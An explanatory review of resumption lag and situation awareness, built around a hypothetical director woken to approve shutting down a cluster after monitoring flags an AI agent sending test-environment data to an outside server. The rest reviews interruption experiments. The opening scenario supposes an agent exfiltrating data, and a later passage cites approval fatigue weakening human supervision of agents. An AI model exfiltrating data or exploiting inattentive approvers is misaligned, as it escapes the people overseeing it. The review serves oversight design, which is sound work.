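# Resumption lag and rebuilding situation awareness after an interruption

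## What is being timed, and where an approver starts

People who return to a task after an interruption are slow to resume it. They look around, try to remember where they were and check whether anything has changed. Psychologists time one stretch of this delay and call it the resumption lag. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the broader term "situation awareness" for what the returning person has to rebuild, which is roughly a grasp of what is going on. People who were never on the task, such as a consultant phoned at home by a hospital about a patient she has not met, face this delay too, and theirs is probably longer.

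Suppose it is three in the morning at an AI company. Monitoring software has flagged an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, for sending data from a test environment to a server outside the company. The engineer on shift wants to shut down the whole cluster of machines, which would stop the agent but also end an expensive training run and wipe memory that investigators will want to examine. Company rules require approval from a director, who is asleep. She is an uninvolved approver, someone who must allow or refuse an action in a situation she has not been following. Her phone rings, and some minutes later she gives her answer.

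Those minutes have four parts. Reaching her takes time because she has to wake, find the phone and open a laptop. Orienting runs from her first look at the situation until she understands it well enough to decide. Deciding means weighing one course against another. Acting covers everything needed to carry out the decision, such as sending a message, entering a password or running a command that takes a minute to complete. In practice the parts overlap, since people lean towards an answer while still reading. All four use up the same time budget, which is the time left before a decision can no longer change the outcome. If the agent will finish copying the data in ten minutes and the director needs four to get to her screen, she has six left to orient, decide and act.

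This section is about orientation time, the time a person takes to understand the situation after a call or alarm. Response time is the time to their first action. The two are easily confused because paging software and system logs record when the call, the reply and the shutdown happened, but not when somebody understood the situation. A director who types "approved" forty seconds after the page has a response time of forty seconds, but she may not understand what she approved.

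### The terms

The terms for interruptions come from a timeline in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003), which uses an office example. Two colleagues are talking when the phone rings. The interruption lag is the time between the warning of an interruption and the interruption itself, in this case between the ring and the start of the call. People use this time to ask the caller to ring back or to tell the colleague when they will be free. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the interrupted task, in this case between the end of the call and the restart of the conversation.

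The timing stops at an action, whether or not it is a good one. Someone who puts down the phone, says "so, as I was saying" and then cannot remember what he was saying has a very short resumption lag. Trafton and colleagues point out that resuming can mean different things. One person picks up at the exact step the call interrupted, while another forgets the conversation and remembers only later, if at all, that he had promised to come back to it.

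There are also two ways to resume a task. A person can retrieve from memory what they were about to do, or reconstruct it by working out what needs doing next from what is in front of them. Trafton and colleagues built their account on retrieval because people seem to retrieve goals even where they could reconstruct them. In that account, the memory of a suspended goal fades unless the person rehearses it or something in view brings it back. The director has no suspended goal, so she can only reconstruct. An interruption lag would not help her, because she had nothing to rehearse before the phone rang.

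In 1995 the human factors researcher Mica Endsley described situation awareness as having three levels. IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* gives them as perceiving elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status. A driver on a wet motorway sees brake lights ahead and a lorry in the next lane (level 1), understands that the traffic is stopping and the lorry blocks her way out (level 2), and expects to hit the car in front within a few seconds unless she brakes now (level 3). For the director, level 1 is knowing that an agent is sending data, where to and since when. Level 2 is knowing whether this is an attack, a fault or a test that somebody forgot to announce. Level 3 is predicting what the agent will have done by half past three if the cluster stays on. A page to the director can supply most of level 1 in a sentence, but the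 other two levels probably take up most of the time.

A person is out of the loop when she is responsible for a process but has stopped following it because automation runs it. For example, a driver who has followed a satnav across a strange town cannot say which way the station is when his phone dies. Experiments on automation have measured this effect in several kinds of work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents are now in the same position. They base much of their position paper on older automation research, starting with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more the system does, the more the operator's skill and awareness of the context decay, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. They add that agents keep asking for permission, and after enough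 requests people stop reading what they approve, a habit known as approval fatigue.

Finally, a decision is informed if the person making it can say what is happening, what each option would do, and what will happen if nobody acts. A patient who agrees to an operation has made an informed decision if she can tell a friend what the surgeon thinks is wrong, what the operation and the tablets would each do, and what to expect if she has neither. An informed decision can still turn out badly. The director may understand everything anyone could know at three in the morning and still choose the option that looks worse a week later.

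### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers can't directly observe when someone understands a situation, so they have to look for outward signs. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies, lists 38 different tools. The one with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter runs a simulation, such as a flight, freezes it at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. These might be how high the other aircraft is, whether it is climbing, and which of the two aircraft will reach the crossing point first. The score is the proportion of right answers. To measure orientation time with SAGAT, the experimenter has to freeze the scene after different delays, such as five seconds for some participants and twenty for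 others, and find the delay beyond which scores stop improving.

The experimenter chooses the technique's questions beforehand, so participants get no credit for noticing something important that the questions don't cover. Because the displays are blank, the questions also partly test memory. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Someone who knows exactly which screen to check may know enough to act, even without remembering what it shows. The technique also can't be used during real incidents, because nobody can freeze them. Of the 25 tools for which the reviews reported a setting, 21 had been used in simulations and 12 in real work.

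Eye tracking avoids the interruption. In driving studies, the researcher can score whether and how soon the driver looks at a hazard, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. This directly measures the time to looking, but a driver can look at the pedestrian while thinking about something else. *Measuring Situation Awareness* classes eye-tracking measures as focused on perception, Endsley's level 1. It is not settled how well bodily signals in general follow the rest of situation awareness. *Physiological measurements of situation awareness*, a 2023 review of twenty-five articles that compared such signals with direct questioning, started from the premise that it was unclear which signals respond to changes in situation awareness.

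An easier way is to infer understanding from what the person does next, such as how quickly she brakes, how many errors she makes, or whether she lands the aircraft. This can overestimate or underestimate understanding. A driver can brake in time because the car in front did, without knowing why, and a pilot who understands his predicament can still fly badly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. An association of that size is meaningful across many people, but it makes one person's performance a weak guide to her understanding.

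Another method is to ask people how well they understand the situation, as most incident calls do ("are you up to speed?"). The best-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is easy to use and interrupts nobody. But most of the studies that compared its scores with answers to factual questions about the situation found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that people rating their own awareness are reporting their confidence and workload. People who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness higher than it was. An approver's statement that she understands the situation is therefore poor evidence that she does.

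### The dispute over situation awareness

Some researchers fault the concept of situation awareness itself. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, published in the same year as Endsley's definition, accepted the term as a description of something that happens between people and their surroundings. He warned against using it as a cause, because it would then end up as the cause of itself. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called lack of situation awareness a "folk model" in 2004. By this they meant a commonsense explanation that is circular, because the error it is supposed to explain is also the evidence that awareness was missing.

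Dekker (2015) went further in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, arguing that to say an operator lost situation awareness is only to say that we know more about the situation now than the operator did then. Anyone can find such a gap in hindsight, and by his account 85 per cent of the Australian Transportation Safety Bureau's reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. His worry was as much moral as scientific. He described a prosecution that treated an operator's loss of situation awareness as criminal negligence after two people had died, and a coroner who applied the phrase to an American jet crew that had bombed British soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007.

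Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that her critics had misunderstood the model. In the journal debate that Carsten and Vanderhaegen introduced, she also defended situation awareness as a distinct concept that helps designers find what is wrong with a system. She denied that using it means blaming the operator.

For timing people, each side has a point. Dekker's objection is strong when someone infers a person's state of mind from an accident that has already happened. It is much weaker against a frozen simulation, because the experimenter has the score before anyone knows how the flight would have ended. But hindsight still affects the choice of questions to some extent. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whom Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote, thought it futile to try to determine the most important contents of situation awareness, since what any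 piece of data means depends on its context. The designer of a simulation knows what matters because she wrote the scenario, but in an AI incident nobody may know until weeks later. A list drawn up then of what the director should have noticed would be just the sort of judgment that Dekker attacks. The definition of an informed decision above avoids part of this problem, because a colleague on the call can ask the director those three things at the time and compare her answers with what the team knows then.

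### Four starting positions

How long orienting takes depends heavily on what the person has in her head when it begins. Four positions cover most cases.

| Starting position | Everyday example | What the person already has | What she has to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to her own suspended task | A cook who left the stove to answer the door | The recipe, her plan, the last step she took | Her place in the plan, and whatever has boiled over |
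| Responsible but not attending | A driver who reads messages while the car steers itself | The purpose of the trip and an old picture of the road | The traffic as it is now |
| Knowing the system but not the present situation | The consultant whom the hospital telephones at home | Medicine, the ward, the usual course of the illness | This patient, tonight |
| Knowing neither | A relative who must consent for an unconscious patient | Perhaps the patient's wishes | What the illness is, what the treatment does and how things stand |

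At an AI company, an engineer who started an agent and went to lunch is returning to her own task. A user who lets an agent run and clicks through its requests is responsible but isn't paying attention. A director who helped build the cluster knows the system. A company lawyer or a government official may have the authority to say no without knowing the system or the situation.

There are good measurements for some positions and hardly any for others, but a time measured in one position can't be used for another, even with a margin added, because the work differs in kind. The cook mostly remembers. The driver has to update an old picture of the situation, the consultant has to fit a new case into knowledge she has had for years, and the relative first has to learn what sepsis is, usually from the same people who want his signature.

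A resumption lag ends at the first action on the task, which in a laboratory can be a mouse click with many more to follow. An uninvolved approver's first action may be the decision itself, so the lag would measure how fast she answered but not whether she had understood what she was deciding.

The material to take in is also much more complex. In an experiment, it fits on one display, and researchers have decided in advance what counts as understanding it correctly. Mitchell and colleagues list what a person needs in order to approve a single step of an AI agent properly: an expert's judgment of that step, a sense of what could go wrong, and knowledge of the agent's plan over many steps, its goals, its present state and what it has already done. The record of all this is long, dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Mitchell and colleagues are describing a user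 who has been present while the agent worked, and the director starts with less context.

The short times may not even be lower bounds for a stranger. With everything else equal, a stranger probably cannot orient faster than someone who was there an hour ago, but everything else is seldom equal. The person who was there may act on an outdated picture, whereas the stranger has no old picture to discard, and a good briefing from the engineer on shift may spare her much of the search.

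An approver's starting point can also change during the night. If the engineer calls the director again at five, the director is returning to her own suspended task, and she remembers the first call and has a view about what the agent was doing. She may well orient herself in a fraction of the time, so a company that timed only second calls could underestimate how long its approvers need on a first call.

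## Returning to one's own interrupted task: the tank-game experiments

When the engineer phones again at five in the morning, the director has a suspended task to return to. Psychologists have studied this starting position more closely than the other three, partly because it suits laboratory experiments. A participant works at a computer, a different task replaces the first one on the screen, and half a minute later the first one comes back. Nearly all the experiments below measure the resumption lag, the time from the first task's return to the first click or key press. The participants were mostly students, who had spent from a few minutes to an hour learning the task.

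### How a suspended goal comes back

Much of this work tests Altmann and Trafton's (2002) memory for goals theory, which treats goals as ordinary memories that fade and interfere with each other. A goal here is an intention to do something next, and it can be as small as "put 105 gallons in the light tank". Older theories assumed that people keep unfinished goals in a kind of stack and take the top one off whenever they finish something, so the right goal is always available. Altmann and Trafton first tried their theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs and often have to set one goal aside while they clear the way for it.

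In their theory each goal has a level of activation, a number for how readily it comes to mind, and at any moment people act on their most active goal. Part of the activation comes from past use. Trafton and colleagues give this part as

activation = ln(n/√T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind since forming it, T is the time since she formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a player decides to fuel a tank and thinks of it four times in the first four seconds. The activation is ln(4/2), or 0.69. Then a radar screen replaces the game and for 32 seconds she thinks only about aircraft. Now n is still 4 but T has grown to 36, so the activation has dropped to ln(4/6), or −0.41. The fading is quick at first and then slow, because each quadrupling of T costs the same 0.69. An unused goal loses as much between the fourth second and the sixteenth as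 between the sixteenth and the sixty-fourth.

Meanwhile she has been using another goal, sorting aircraft. If she brought it to mind ten times in the 32 seconds, its activation is ln(10/√32), or 0.57, when the tank game returns. This is higher than the tank goal's activation, so without a reminder she keeps thinking about aircraft. Altmann and Trafton call this competition from other goals the interference level, and a suspended goal's activation has to rise above it before the goal can guide action again.

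With four seconds' warning, the player could have rehearsed the tank goal by repeating it to herself four more times. Its activation on her return would then be ln(8/√40), or 0.24, which is still below the radar goal's. The remaining activation has to come from priming, the boost a goal receives when the person notices something she has linked with it. If the sight of the half-filled tank adds 0.5, the rehearsed goal reaches 0.74 and exceeds the radar goal, while the unrehearsed one reaches only 0.09. In the theory, a suspended goal always needs such a cue because it has had longer to fade than the goal of the interrupting task. The cue works only if she linked it with the goal before she left and it is still there when she comes back.

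The formula is a simplified version of one in ACT-R, a general theory of thinking that researchers run as a computer model. In ACT-R, the effect of each past use of a memory fades separately. Activation is the logarithm of a sum with one term for each use, and each term is 1 divided by the square root of the time since that use. If the uses are evenly spaced, the sum comes to 2n/√T, and Trafton and colleagues dropped the 2 so that activation would be zero when n and T are both 1. If someone repeats a goal in a burst and then drops it, the uses are not evenly spaced, and the goal fades further under the full formula than under the simplified one. Trafton and colleagues trusted the simplified formula for intervals of up to a few tens of seconds, so it cannot predict much about a two-hour interruption like that of the director who went back to bed.

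### Eight seconds' warning

The tank game was designed to give players a lot to keep track of. A player has to destroy three destinations with heavy and light tanks, and decides how much fuel and ammunition each tank carries. More fuel means more range but less firepower. Rivers and sand dunes use up extra fuel, and the outcome of an attack depends partly on chance, so the player is usually partway through a calculation.

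Trafton and colleagues recruited 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, aged 18 to 63, trained them for an hour, and brought them back the next day for three 20-minute sessions with ten interruptions each. In each interruption, participants spent about half a minute sorting icons on a simulated radar screen into hostile and neutral. For eight participants, a small window with a pair of eyes flashed in the corner as a warning, the mouse and keyboard froze, and the radar screen appeared eight seconds later. The other nine went straight to the radar. Nobody suggested that either group prepare. When the game came back, the software had moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated every window so that players could not use either to find their place.

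Everyone talked aloud while playing. In the transcripts, players who had a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, and players without one prepared for 3.1. One unwarned player kept repeating the distance to a refinery between judgements about aircraft. Of the remarks people made to prepare, 62 per cent concerned what to do on return and 38 per cent the state of the game when it was interrupted, and 79 per cent referred to something visible on the screen. These counts include only preparation that people voiced, so they may have prepared more often.

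Warned players resumed about four seconds faster, but the advantage did not last. Because some people play faster than others, Trafton and colleagues calculated a disruption score by subtracting each player's usual gap between clicks from their resumption lag. The unwarned group's score fell from session to session, while the warned group's hardly changed. From the second session on, the two groups no longer differed reliably. In the third, resuming took slightly over a second longer than the usual gap between clicks. Trafton and colleagues suspected that the unwarned players adapted because the interruptions were disruptive enough to force them to, and that the last second or so is a delay from switching tasks that practice cannot remove.

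With eight people in one group and nine in the other, a real difference could easily have gone undetected in the later sessions. The warning also lost time overall, since it took eight seconds and saved four. Trafton and colleagues thought a warning of one or two seconds would work just as well, because in their theory fixing a goal in memory takes about that long.

### After the first click

Players have not fully recovered when they make their first click after an interruption. In *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2007) ran the tank game again with 375 undergraduates and 13,377 interruptions of 30 to 45 seconds, timing each of the first ten responses after the return. An uninterrupted player responds roughly once a second. After an interruption, the first response was much slower, the second less so, and the times levelled off at around the tenth response,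 about 15 seconds after the return. In total, an interruption delayed the player by 4 to 5 seconds.

Altmann and Trafton explain the gradual recovery by the way a player's understanding of the game hangs together. Her goals, the steps of her plan and the results of her earlier moves are linked in memory, so each piece she recovers makes the next one easier to recover. They put this into a formula:

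RT(p) = F · exp(1 − Σ assoc^(i−1)), summed from i = 1 to p

RT(p) is the time in seconds that the player takes to make her pth response after she returns. F is the time for the first response, when she has not yet recovered anything that could help. The term assoc, a number below 1, is the strength of the link between neighbouring pieces. Links weaken by the same factor with each further step, so a neighbour contributes assoc, the piece beyond it assoc², and so on. The sum begins with assoc⁰, which is 1 and cancels the 1 in front of the sum, so the first response takes exactly F.

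For the second 20-minute block of play, the average values were F = 3.97 seconds and assoc = 0.504. They give these times:

| Response after the return | Help from pieces already recovered | Time for the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 3.97 s |
| 2nd | 0.504 | 2.40 s |
| 3rd | 0.758 | 1.86 s |
| 4th | 0.886 | 1.64 s |
| 5th | 0.951 | 1.53 s |
| 10th | 1.014 | 1.44 s |

The sum never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.504), or 2.016, however many responses follow, so the response time never drops below 3.97 · exp(−1.016), which is about 1.4 seconds. The time above that floor adds up to 4.3 seconds over ten responses, in line with the 4 to 5 that Altmann and Trafton measured. The first response accounts for 2.5 of the 4.3 seconds, so even in a game, timing only the first response misses about two fifths of the extra time needed to resume the task.

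The fit is decent, with the curve accounting on average for 57 to 66 per cent of the variation in a player's times. Between the first block and the second, assoc rose from 0.464 to 0.504, which Altmann and Trafton took to mean that the links grew stronger with practice as players settled into routines. They admitted that players might simply have been warming up to a single goal, since people recall the same item faster each time they recall it. They preferred their own account because it also explained the effect of practice, and left the question to later experiments.

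This study also tested warnings of five lengths, from 0.3 to 4.3 seconds. Four extra seconds of warning made the first response about one second faster but did not speed up later ones. During the warning, some players could still see the game, others saw a dark screen, and a third group could keep playing. The third group did not recover fastest, and the differences among the groups were not reliable. Altmann and Trafton had expected that group to be fastest because its players could finish a thought before leaving it. This study had over twenty times as many participants as the 2003 experiment, so it provides better evidence on warnings. It suggests that they help a little with the first step and hardly at all with rebuilding the rest.

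Recovery is much shorter for simple tasks. When people judge whether digits are odd or even and then resume after a short break, they are back to normal speed by the second response. Altmann and Trafton attribute this to there being only one step to remember. If that is right, recovery takes longer as the amount of connected material grows. But this formula can't be used to calculate the director's recovery, because Altmann and Trafton fitted F and assoc to mouse clicks in a game where the next click always comes soon. They did connect their result to situation awareness, suggesting that having enough of the context back in mind is quite possibly necessary for it but probably not sufficient.

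### Longer and more demanding interruptions

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested whether the length of an interruption and what people do during it affect how they resume a task. Students set a simulated video recorder to record a programme by clicking to enter its start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and they had to follow a moving aircraft symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, with twelve students, an ordinary click took 0.95 seconds and the first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds.

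A second experiment used interruptions of 3, 8, 13, 23, 38 and 58 seconds. The resumption lag grew with the logarithm of the interruption's length, as the theory predicts for a memory that fades quickly at first and then slowly. On the fitted curve, the first click takes about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 after 13 seconds and 1.8 after 58. The lags after 38 and 58 seconds did not differ reliably. This may explain why some earlier experiments found that length made no difference. The best known of them, from 1989, used interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes, and most of the fading would already have happened by 30 seconds. Those experiments also mostly measured performance on the whole task, which hides a difference of a few tenths of a second.

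Extrapolated to an hour's interruption, the same curve would give a lag of about 2.6 seconds. That seems too short for a task like writing a report, and Monk and colleagues drew no conclusions about interruptions longer than one minute. Participants in their task only had to remember which button to press next, so forgetting it completely would delay them by only a second or two.

The third experiment varied how demanding the interruption was. Some of the 36 students looked at a blank screen, some tracked the aircraft, and some listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. Their first click afterwards took 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds respectively. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to that time for the students who judged letters and 11 for those who looked at the blank screen. The students who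 judged letters also clicked the wrong thing 6 per cent of the time, against 1 or 2 per cent in the other groups. Monk and colleagues concluded that judging the letters had taken up the attention the students would have used to rehearse. But the students with the blank screen were free to rehearse and still slowed down as the interruptions got longer, so rehearsing does not seem to stop the fading altogether.

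These differences are real but small. Monk and colleagues cite driving research in which a 0.3-second delay greatly raised the odds of a collision. An approver with ten minutes can ignore half a second, but she should perhaps conclude from the third experiment that returning from another crisis is harder than returning from a rest.

### What is on the screen on return

Of the theory's claims, the one about cues has the clearest practical use. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested it in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player moves coloured discs between three pegs, one at a time, until they match a picture. Hodgetts and Jones had used the same puzzle in a companion paper to show that longer and more complex interruptions were more disruptive. Here they interrupted six-move problems after the third move with a mood questionnaire that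 took about six seconds, and timed the player from closing the questionnaire to completing the fourth move. They therefore timed a longer interval than Monk did, because a move takes two clicks.

Without an interruption, the fourth move took 3.5 seconds. It took 6.7 seconds when the questionnaire immediately covered the whole screen, and 4.8 when the puzzle first froze in full view for two seconds. That was about the same as when the questionnaire sat in a corner and the puzzle stayed visible throughout (4.9). As with the tank game, though, the two-second pause took about as long as it saved.

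Next, Hodgetts and Jones swapped the colours of the discs while the player filled in the questionnaire. They changed the target picture to match, so the remaining moves were the same. The fourth move took 5.7 seconds, compared with 4.8 when nothing had changed. Changing the colour of the pegs, which does not matter for solving the puzzle, had no effect. In a last experiment, a three-second pause before the questionnaire sped up the return only if the discs kept their colours. Players had apparently tied the next move to a particular disc, so their preparation did not help when that disc changed colour.

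The pause is evidence against Anderson and Douglass's rival theory from 2001, which held that people rarely prepare because they can usually reconstruct the goal. The swapped colours are weaker evidence because, as Hodgetts and Jones acknowledge, a puzzle that looked different would also slow a player who was reconstructing the goal. The results are also somewhat at odds with the 2007 tank experiment, in which seeing the game during the warning made no difference. Altmann and Trafton attributed the discrepancy to the difference between the tasks, which is plausible, since a player can take in five discs at a glance but not half a dozen windows of fuel and ammunition. Cues probably matter in both tasks, but a few seconds of looking seems to preserve less when there is more to look at.

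### Losing one's place

People who return to a task quickly can still return to the wrong step. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had people make a series of small judgements in a fixed order, such as whether a letter was nearer the start or the end of the alphabet. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors, in which a person repeats or skips a step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Mistakes in carrying out the correct step did not become more common. The shorter interruption consisted of typing two letters and lasted no longer than a step of the main task. Altmann told Medical Xpress (2013) that the time away was therefore probably not the cause, and that the errors came from having to shift attention.

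Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, found the same pattern. Their participants judged digits in a fixed sequence of six steps (odd or even, above or below five, and so on), and sometimes had to classify letters for two or four seconds before the second, third or fourth step. In the 42 people whose data they kept, the first response after an interruption took 1.86 seconds, against 1.31 for the same step without one. Sequence errors rose from 1.5 to 7.3 per cent, and other errors did not rise reliably. During the main task, the screen showed the order of the steps but not which ones were already done, so people still lost their place.

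The delay also depended on when the interruption came. Breaks before the third step delayed people by 639 milliseconds, against 485 before the second and 515 before the fourth. The version of memory for goals that covers sequences predicts a steady rise, because each completed step leaves another memory to confuse with the last one. Hirsch and colleagues think their participants had grouped the six steps into two sets of three, so that a break before the fourth step fell between the sets. People may remember finished groups as well as finished steps, which would extend the theory. Or they may reconstruct where they were, as a warehouse worker interrupted by a robot might run down the ticks on his picking list to find the next item. It would then be quicker to establish that the first set was finished than that two of its steps were. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and theorists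 continue to build on memory for goals. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, for instance, applies it to how people remember to carry out intentions later.

In an AI incident, errors after an interruption matter more than milliseconds of delay in resuming. If the engineer on shift breaks off a shutdown procedure to phone the director, he may resume it within seconds but skip the step that saves the system's memory for investigators. Ticking off each step as he finishes it would help, because he could see where he had stopped without having to remember.

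### What the players already knew

These tasks did not progress while the players were away. In the 2007 tank game the software restored the display exactly as it stood after the last response, and even Hodgetts and Jones, who recoloured the discs, left their positions and the solution unchanged. This keeps the measurement clean, but a suspended incident continues to develop, and people have a harder job returning to a task that has changed. Almost none of the breaks lasted longer than a minute, and the measurements provide little evidence of whether people went on to play well. Altmann and Trafton found errors in the tank game hard to define, and the final scores varied too much to reveal any effect of the interruptions.

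Above all, the players were all returning to their own tasks. They had learned the rules, formed the plan and taken the last step themselves. None of the experiments asked someone who had never seen the game to decide what to do next in a half-finished mission. The closest comparison is a check that Hodgetts and Jones made on their own results. Players took 19 to 20 seconds to make the first move on a new six-move problem, but only about six seconds to resume a problem after an interruption. Hodgetts and Jones took this gap as evidence that people retain some knowledge of the plan, rather than simply planning again from the beginning.

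The comparison is rough, because players were told to plan the whole solution before they started, and only three moves were left when the interruption came. Still, the same players, working on the same puzzle with only coloured discs to think about, took about three times as long on their first look as on their return, even though they already knew the rules.

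## Returning to a scene that has changed: tracking, air-defence and air-traffic experiments

The tank game paused while its players sorted radar icons, so what they remembered was still true when they returned. The situation in many jobs keeps changing during an interruption. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, 44 participants guided simulated aircraft to a landing, and for half of them a phone rang as the third aircraft began its final approach. Taking the call and passing on the message took about 15 seconds. A real airliner on approach flies roughly a kilometre in that time, so a controller who relied on its position before the call would be wrong by about that distance.

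An outdated mental picture is also hard to correct. If an aircraft descended during the call, the screen shows only its current altitude when the controller returns, so the controller must remember the earlier altitude to notice the change.

### Recalling the old scene or reconstructing the new one

Memory for goals attributes a slow return to an intention that has faded and needs a cue to revive it. Threaded cognition, a theory of multitasking by Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen, focuses on the working information a task requires, such as the digit carried in a long sum. In their account, the mind can hold this information for only one task at a time. An interruption that needs the space displaces the first task's information, and the person has to recall it afterwards. Recall works if the task has not changed, but otherwise the old information is obsolete and, they argue, the person must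 reconstruct the situation by looking over the screen.

If recovery depends mainly on recall, people with good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, should recover best. If it depends mainly on reconstruction, people who search a display quickly should have the advantage, especially after a long absence. Labonté and Vachon tested these predictions on 110 students and employees of Université Laval in Quebec in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021).

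Participants watched twelve dots, five red and seven black, drift around a white rectangle. After 15 to 25 seconds all the dots stopped and turned black, and participants had to click on the five that had been red. In three quarters of the trials the display first disappeared for 5, 15 or 30 seconds, and participants judged whether sums were correct while the hidden dots kept moving. The resumption lag was the time between the dots reappearing and the first click.

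Longer interruptions made people slower and less accurate. In Labonté and Vachon's linear fit, the average participant makes the first click after about 2.0 seconds with no interruption, 2.3 after a 5-second one, 2.8 after 15 seconds and 3.6 after 30. Accuracy fell by about 0.075 dots for each second away. After a 30-second interruption, people picked out an average of 2.53 of the five dots that had been red, less than half a dot more than the 2.08 expected from pure guessing.

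Labonté and Vachon measured working memory by having people memorise series of letters while checking arithmetic, and visual search by timing how quickly they could tell whether there was an F among Es and tilted Ts. Doing well on one test did not predict doing well on the other. People with better working memory identified more dots at every length of interruption, but they did not resume any faster. Their advantage in identifying dots did not shrink with longer interruptions, although Labonté and Vachon had expected it to. People who searched faster did resume faster after 15 and 30 seconds. After 5 seconds there was a hint of the same link, but the analysis as a whole was not statistically significant.

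Both effects are small. A person whose memory score was one standard deviation above average found about an eighth of a dot more. The two abilities together accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences between people in how fast they resumed after the longer interruptions.

The experiment also favoured memory in some respects. Even the fastest dot covered less than a third of the rectangle's width in 30 seconds, so its old position remained a fair guide to its new one. And because every dot looked the same on return, participants could not tell from the screen which ones had been red. Labonté and Vachon concede that people probably could not have reconstructed this scene without some memory of it. Someone who returns to a real radar screen or an incident log can reconstruct much more from its labels and times.

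The results fit neither theory neatly. Memory for goals explains little about a task where nobody forgets that the goal is to follow the red dots. Threaded cognition explains more, but the old picture was more useful than it predicts, and still helped a little after 30 seconds. The old picture also seems to matter in a simulation of naval warfare. Labonté, Tremblay and Vachon, in *Effects of a Warning on Interruption Recovery in Dynamic Settings*, found that eight seconds' warning of an interruption made people's decisions afterwards quicker and more accurate, which would be surprising if everything they had prepared were out of date by the time they returned.

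### Changes that leave no trace

St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery from an interruption into four stages. People prepare for the interruption, retrieve their goals afterwards, detect what has changed, and then update their picture of the situation and choose a response. Experiments on tasks that don't change during the interruption can only cover the first two stages. St. John and Smallman think designers have neglected the third because everyone overestimates how well people notice changes.

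When something changes in full view, the movement or flicker draws the eye. That cue is lost if the view goes blank for a moment while the change happens. In experiments on this effect, called change blindness, people look at two versions of a picture with a short blank between them, and they need time and effort to spot a prominent difference. To find it they must remember the first version in detail, and they seldom do, because they take in only the details they need at the time. People returning to a radar screen also have to work out which object is which. If dozens of similar symbols have all moved, it may be nearly impossible to tell which one is the aircraft that was near the coast two minutes ago.

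St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, measured how much people miss. Their 35 participants watched a map of a sea resembling the Persian Gulf, with a warship in the middle and about 50 aircraft around it. In each 15-minute scenario, they had to report about 36 significant changes, such as an unidentified aircraft suddenly descending, speeding up or turning towards the ship. The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept flying. The researchers timed each response from the change to the correct report, excluding any time when the screen was blank.

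With only the map, people took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption. These averages exclude changes they never reported. According to St. John and Smallman, people without an aid missed 30 per cent of the changes that happened while they were watching and as many as 48 per cent of those that happened during interruptions.

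About half of the changes were aircraft crossing one of three rings drawn at 75, 50 and 25 miles from the ship. These were easy to spot, because an aircraft just inside a ring has probably just crossed it. A sudden descent left no such evidence, because the map did not show altitude. A participant who suspected a descent had to click on the aircraft and read its current altitude, with nothing to compare it to. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, note that displays of this kind typically show only the current situation.

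### Replay, markers and a list of changes

St. John and colleagues gave some participants the plain map and the others the map with one of four aids. About seven people used each version. The most obvious aid was instant replay. When a participant pressed a button, the map jumped back to the start of the latest interruption and ran forward to the present at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took six seconds to watch.

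People with the replay took 32 seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption, nine seconds longer than people with no aid, and they reported only about half of the changes. Speeding up the replay does not make a small change easier to notice, and viewers aren't watching the current situation while it plays. Participants still relied on it, pressing the button more than 30 times per scenario, although each scenario had only five interruptions.

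A second version of the replay marked each changed aircraft with a red triangle and a popping sound. People missed fewer changes than with the plain replay, but the triangles vanished as soon as the replay ended. Another group had no replay and saw the triangles on the live map, where they stayed until the participant reported the change. This group missed even fewer changes but made more errors than any other, because a triangle shows that something about an aircraft has changed but not what, and participants often guessed.

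The last group had a table beside the map. For each change, the software added a row with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Clicking on a row circled the aircraft on the map. People with the table missed no changes, made the fewest errors and responded 57 per cent faster than people with no aid. They took about one second to report a change that happened as they watched and ten seconds to report one that happened during an interruption, probably because several changes were waiting at once.

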